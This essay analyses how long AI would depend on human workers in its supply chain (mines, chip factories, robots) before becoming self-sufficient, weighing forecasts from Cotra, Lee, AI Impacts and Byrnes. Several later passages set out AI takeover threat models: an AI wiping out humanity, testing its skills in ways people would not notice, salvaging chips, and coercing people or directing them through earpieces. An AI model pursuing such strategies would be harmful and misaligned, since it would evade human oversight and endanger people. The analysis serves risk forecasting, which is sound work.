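People who follow AI closely also disagree widely about its future abilities. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Even if Kokotajlo is right, a superintelligent AI would not be self-sufficient until it had the robots, factories and power supplies it needed.

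Lee would look mainly at the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots, while Cotra would look at how much of the AI supply chain machines had taken over, whatever their shape. Her approach is better at detecting redesign, because a redesigned factory may not need any humanoid robots.

### The scattered last 1 percent

Lee expects companies to prefer specialized machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, and to hire a person for the rest. That person might carry parts to a robot bolted to the floor, or unload a self-driving truck. Other jobs would be in mines, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces where someone has to connect fibers. If AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, Lee says, somebody has to be at that mine to do the part the machines can't.

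Because the work is spread out, 1 percent of the work can require much more than 1 percent of the people. Suppose AI depends on 10,000 sites, and each needs someone on hand day and night. If it takes five people to cover the shifts at each site, AI would need 50,000 people, even if each had only ten minutes of work a day. Lee thinks the real number would be far higher.

Redesign could gather some of this work into fewer places. If every part of a system came in a standard cartridge, as in Turyshev's design for orbit, a driverless vehicle could take broken cartridges to a central workshop. A radio link could replace some of the fibers in crawl spaces, though it would carry less data. AI might also find a substitute for the material from Chile. Cotra writes that a growing AI population would have to do this repeatedly anyway as it used up its sources of power and raw materials.

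But a mine, a telephone pole and a crawl space would each need a different redesign, and there are many such places. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. Her forecast therefore doesn't depend on bypassing them, and she didn't claim that AI would design out the thousands of components in the supply chain when Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, asked about them. If many steps can also be bypassed, Cotra has a further reason to expect an early date, and the scattered jobs Lee points to would matter less than he thinks.

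### Small machines that copy themselves

Cotra also describes a route that needs few ordinary robots. AI systems much more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological, self-copying machines. In her Planned Obsolescence post, she imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines, somewhat like bacteria, that use common elements such as carbon and oxygen and reproduce within hours.

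This would be the largest bypass, because such machines could eliminate the need for chip factories, most mines and most repairs. Nobody would have to automate or simplify those steps one by one.

Bacteria show that machinery of this kind is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could design it soon. Lee points out that airplanes outdo birds in some ways, but that nobody is close to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but that it might take decades. Past redesigns offer little guidance because containers and tomato harvesters mostly combined parts that people already knew how to make. Even then, breeding the tomato took about twenty years. Cotra acknowledges that she and Lee disagree about how fast a much more intelligent system could discover new technology,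 and neither has much evidence.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee questions whether AI would have the tacit knowledge needed to run a chip factory. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Cotra gives two ways AI might acquire it. Companies could train AI on the work of chip engineers, because automating that work would be profitable. Or AI could become good enough at learning in general to pick up an unfamiliar job by trial and error, even if it did the job badly at first.

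Training on the engineers' work requires access to the engineers and their machines while the engineers still work there, but the companies that own the factories have good reason to allow this if they expect to profit. Trial and error is slow because a wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory. A designer who waits for finished chips gets about four rounds of experiments a year, however intelligent the designer is. Running many experiments in parallel and measuring wafers partway through would both help.

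A redesign could reduce the need for this knowledge or add to it. If AI could manage with older, coarser chips, it could use processes that several companies already understand well. Switching to a warehouse full of new electron-beam machines would increase the need, because nobody has run a chip industry that way and there would be no experienced engineers to learn from.

### The danger of an untested supply chain

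AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues in a post that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. The power grid would fail, and the group estimates that AI chips last only five to seven years. An AI might believe it could rebuild everything, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, because most people have such hands and still can't do most skilled jobs.

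The AI could test the skills first, but the post argues that people would be more likely to notice this. It is much easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. The AI could also try to persuade or force skilled people to help, but it would need the cooperation of people across the world.

Byrnes replied that the post overlooked obvious partial mitigations because it did not try to think through the problem from the AI's point of view. He agreed that AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how much longer.

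Byrnes has elsewhere suggested one possible form of such a mitigation. An AI with a few working robots and off-grid solar panels could salvage chips and spare parts from what people had left behind, and would then have a long time to rebuild the rest. He concedes that building a chip industry would take a long while.

The evidence is mixed. Project Natick's servers lasted well in a sealed vessel, so salvaged chips might last longer than the five to seven years given in the AI Impacts post, at least if AI ran them gently. Robots are a bigger problem because they have moving parts. If a robot lasts six months but takes eight months to build its replacement, the number of robots falls until none are left, however long the chips last. The number grows if a robot lasts eight months and takes six to build its replacement.

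Redesign makes the gamble worse in one way, because a new supply chain would have an even shorter track record than the present one. But a simpler chain would be easier to test, and the tests would be smaller and harder to notice. Even visible tests protect people only if they treat them as a warning. Companies would like to run mines and chip factories with hardly any staff, so the owners could pay for much of the testing and do it in public as ordinary business.

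### New steps, moved steps and cheap steps

Every redesign brings its own dependencies, but they prolong AI's need for people only if machines can't handle them.

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from public-sector jobs that a language model redesigned around AI. The model changed at least one task in 96 percent of the jobs, but removed and replaced only 12 percent of the original tasks. It often replaced a task with the duty to oversee an AI system doing it. The extra work in the new jobs scored 0.55 on average for exposure to AI, compared with 0.41 for the tasks that people kept, which suggests AI could soon take over much of the new human work. However, these were redesigns on paper, and the model's assignment was to redesign jobs for people, which favored leaving them something to do.

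By contrast, moving work to other people does not make AI less dependent on human labor. Lee's specialized robots would depend on the people who make them and the people who carry parts to them. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, not counting those who make the parts. That is few people compared with the work 10 million robots could do, so most of the labor saving would be real. But if nobody was left to staff those factories, all the robots would eventually wear out and not be replaced.

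Companies often keep human steps they could remove because removing them isn't worth the money, as in car assembly. So the fact that a cheap human step still exists is only weak evidence that it's necessary. The evidence is stronger when companies have spent heavily on removing the step and failed.

Human steps that would be easy to replace still matter, though, because self-sufficiency depends on what is already in place when the people are gone. Suppose a factory could easily install a pump but pays someone to refill a chemical tank by hand. If that person disappears, the factory stops when the tank runs dry. An AI would need to have found and replaced every such step beforehand, or have enough supplies and working robots to do it afterward.

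### Sooner or more suddenly

Redesign could make self-sufficient AI arrive sooner, and it could make it arrive more suddenly, but one doesn't imply the other.

AI could bypass the last human steps sooner partly because the new process doesn't have to work well. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, describes three stages by what happens to a sector's output when the people leave. At *adequacy*, machines can produce something without people, even if output falls catastrophically. At *parity*, removing the AI would slow production more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, because they only slow the work down. She says no major sector of the economy has reached adequacy, since removing the people would stop production completely.

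Bypassing matters most for adequacy. An AI with no people to rely on might have a use for a simple chipmaking process with a tenth of the output, even though a company that wants to make as many chips as possible would not. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that nobody would hand over AI research when AI could barely do it, so it would be hard to tell when that point had passed. It would also be hard to tell when AI could make chips by a crude method that nobody had a commercial reason to try. She suggests at the end of the post that once AI can learn new skills from far less data, adequacy in AI production will mainly depend on putting AI in enough places and giving it enough robots and other machines to operate.

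The change could come more suddenly because one redesign can remove many steps at once. A bank that closes a branch no longer needs anyone to do the dozens of small jobs there. Demirer and colleagues expect something similar when AI can reliably do a long chain of steps, since a company may then hand over the whole chain at once. In an October revision, they also tested their theory on business processes whose order practitioners had documented, rather than relying only on an order supplied by a language model. AI again tended to do adjacent steps.

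But somebody has to build the new process first. In Denain and Rivière's forecast for humanoid robots, building factories takes most of the first year after a surge in demand. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

Suppose ten old plants employ 2,000 people each, and a new design needs only 100 people per plant. If replacing all ten takes four years, the number of operating staff stays at 20,000 for four years and then drops to 1,000. If robots instead took over the old plants' jobs one at a time, the number of staff might reach 1,000 in the same year, but it would decline steadily. In this example, the redesign makes the drop more abrupt but doesn't make it happen earlier. Construction of the new plants would give four years' warning, which someone following only the task list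 would miss.

### Counting the people AI needs

Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, work out how many people it needs, and track that number over time. In Cotra and Lee's interview, she asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems, and how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions. She guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people.

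The number of people an AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. An AI that needs a million people would have to keep a large part of an economy working. If it needs only hundreds or a few thousand, Cotra says, people it had coerced or who had chosen to help it might be enough. The argument that AI can't easily win over skilled people spread across the world weakens as the number falls.

She also raises the possibility that AI could direct unskilled people through earpieces, with cameras on their heads so it can see their work. Lee thinks this could work in principle a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, but that it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. Untrained people are easier to replace than specialists, so a useful count of the workers AI depends on would list specialists separately.

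The next table uses invented numbers to show how different changes would affect the count. The example starts with an AI company that has 300 operating staff and relies on 700 more people at its suppliers. The amount of AI stays the same throughout.

| Change | Company's own staff | Everyone in the supply chain | Specialists among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 1,000 | 200 |
| A redesign eliminates 100 unskilled jobs at the company | 200 | 900 | 200 |
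| The company moves those 100 jobs to a supplier | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| The redesign eliminates the 100 jobs, but suppliers need 60 more unskilled people | 200 | 960 | 200 |
| Untrained people following an AI's directions replace 150 specialists | 300 | 1,000 | 50 |

The company's own payroll falls by 100 people whether the work is eliminated or moved to a supplier, so the count has to include suppliers and their suppliers. It also has to allow for growth in AI. If the amount of AI grows tenfold while each unit needs a fifth as many people, the total number of people doubles, even though AI depends less on each of them.

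Counting the people who work in the supply chain is much easier than finding out which of them are necessary. Some do work that machines at a similar plant already do, and others do work that could stop for months before anyone noticed. Researchers could compare plants that make the same thing with different numbers of staff, or record how long a plant keeps running when a particular team is on strike or on holiday.

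Even a perfect count of the people AI needs would describe only the current supply chain. To account for redesign, researchers would also have to estimate how many people AI would still need after changes that someone could build within, say, two years. If the second number were much lower, it would mean that people were doing many of the steps only because nobody had yet had a good reason to remove them.
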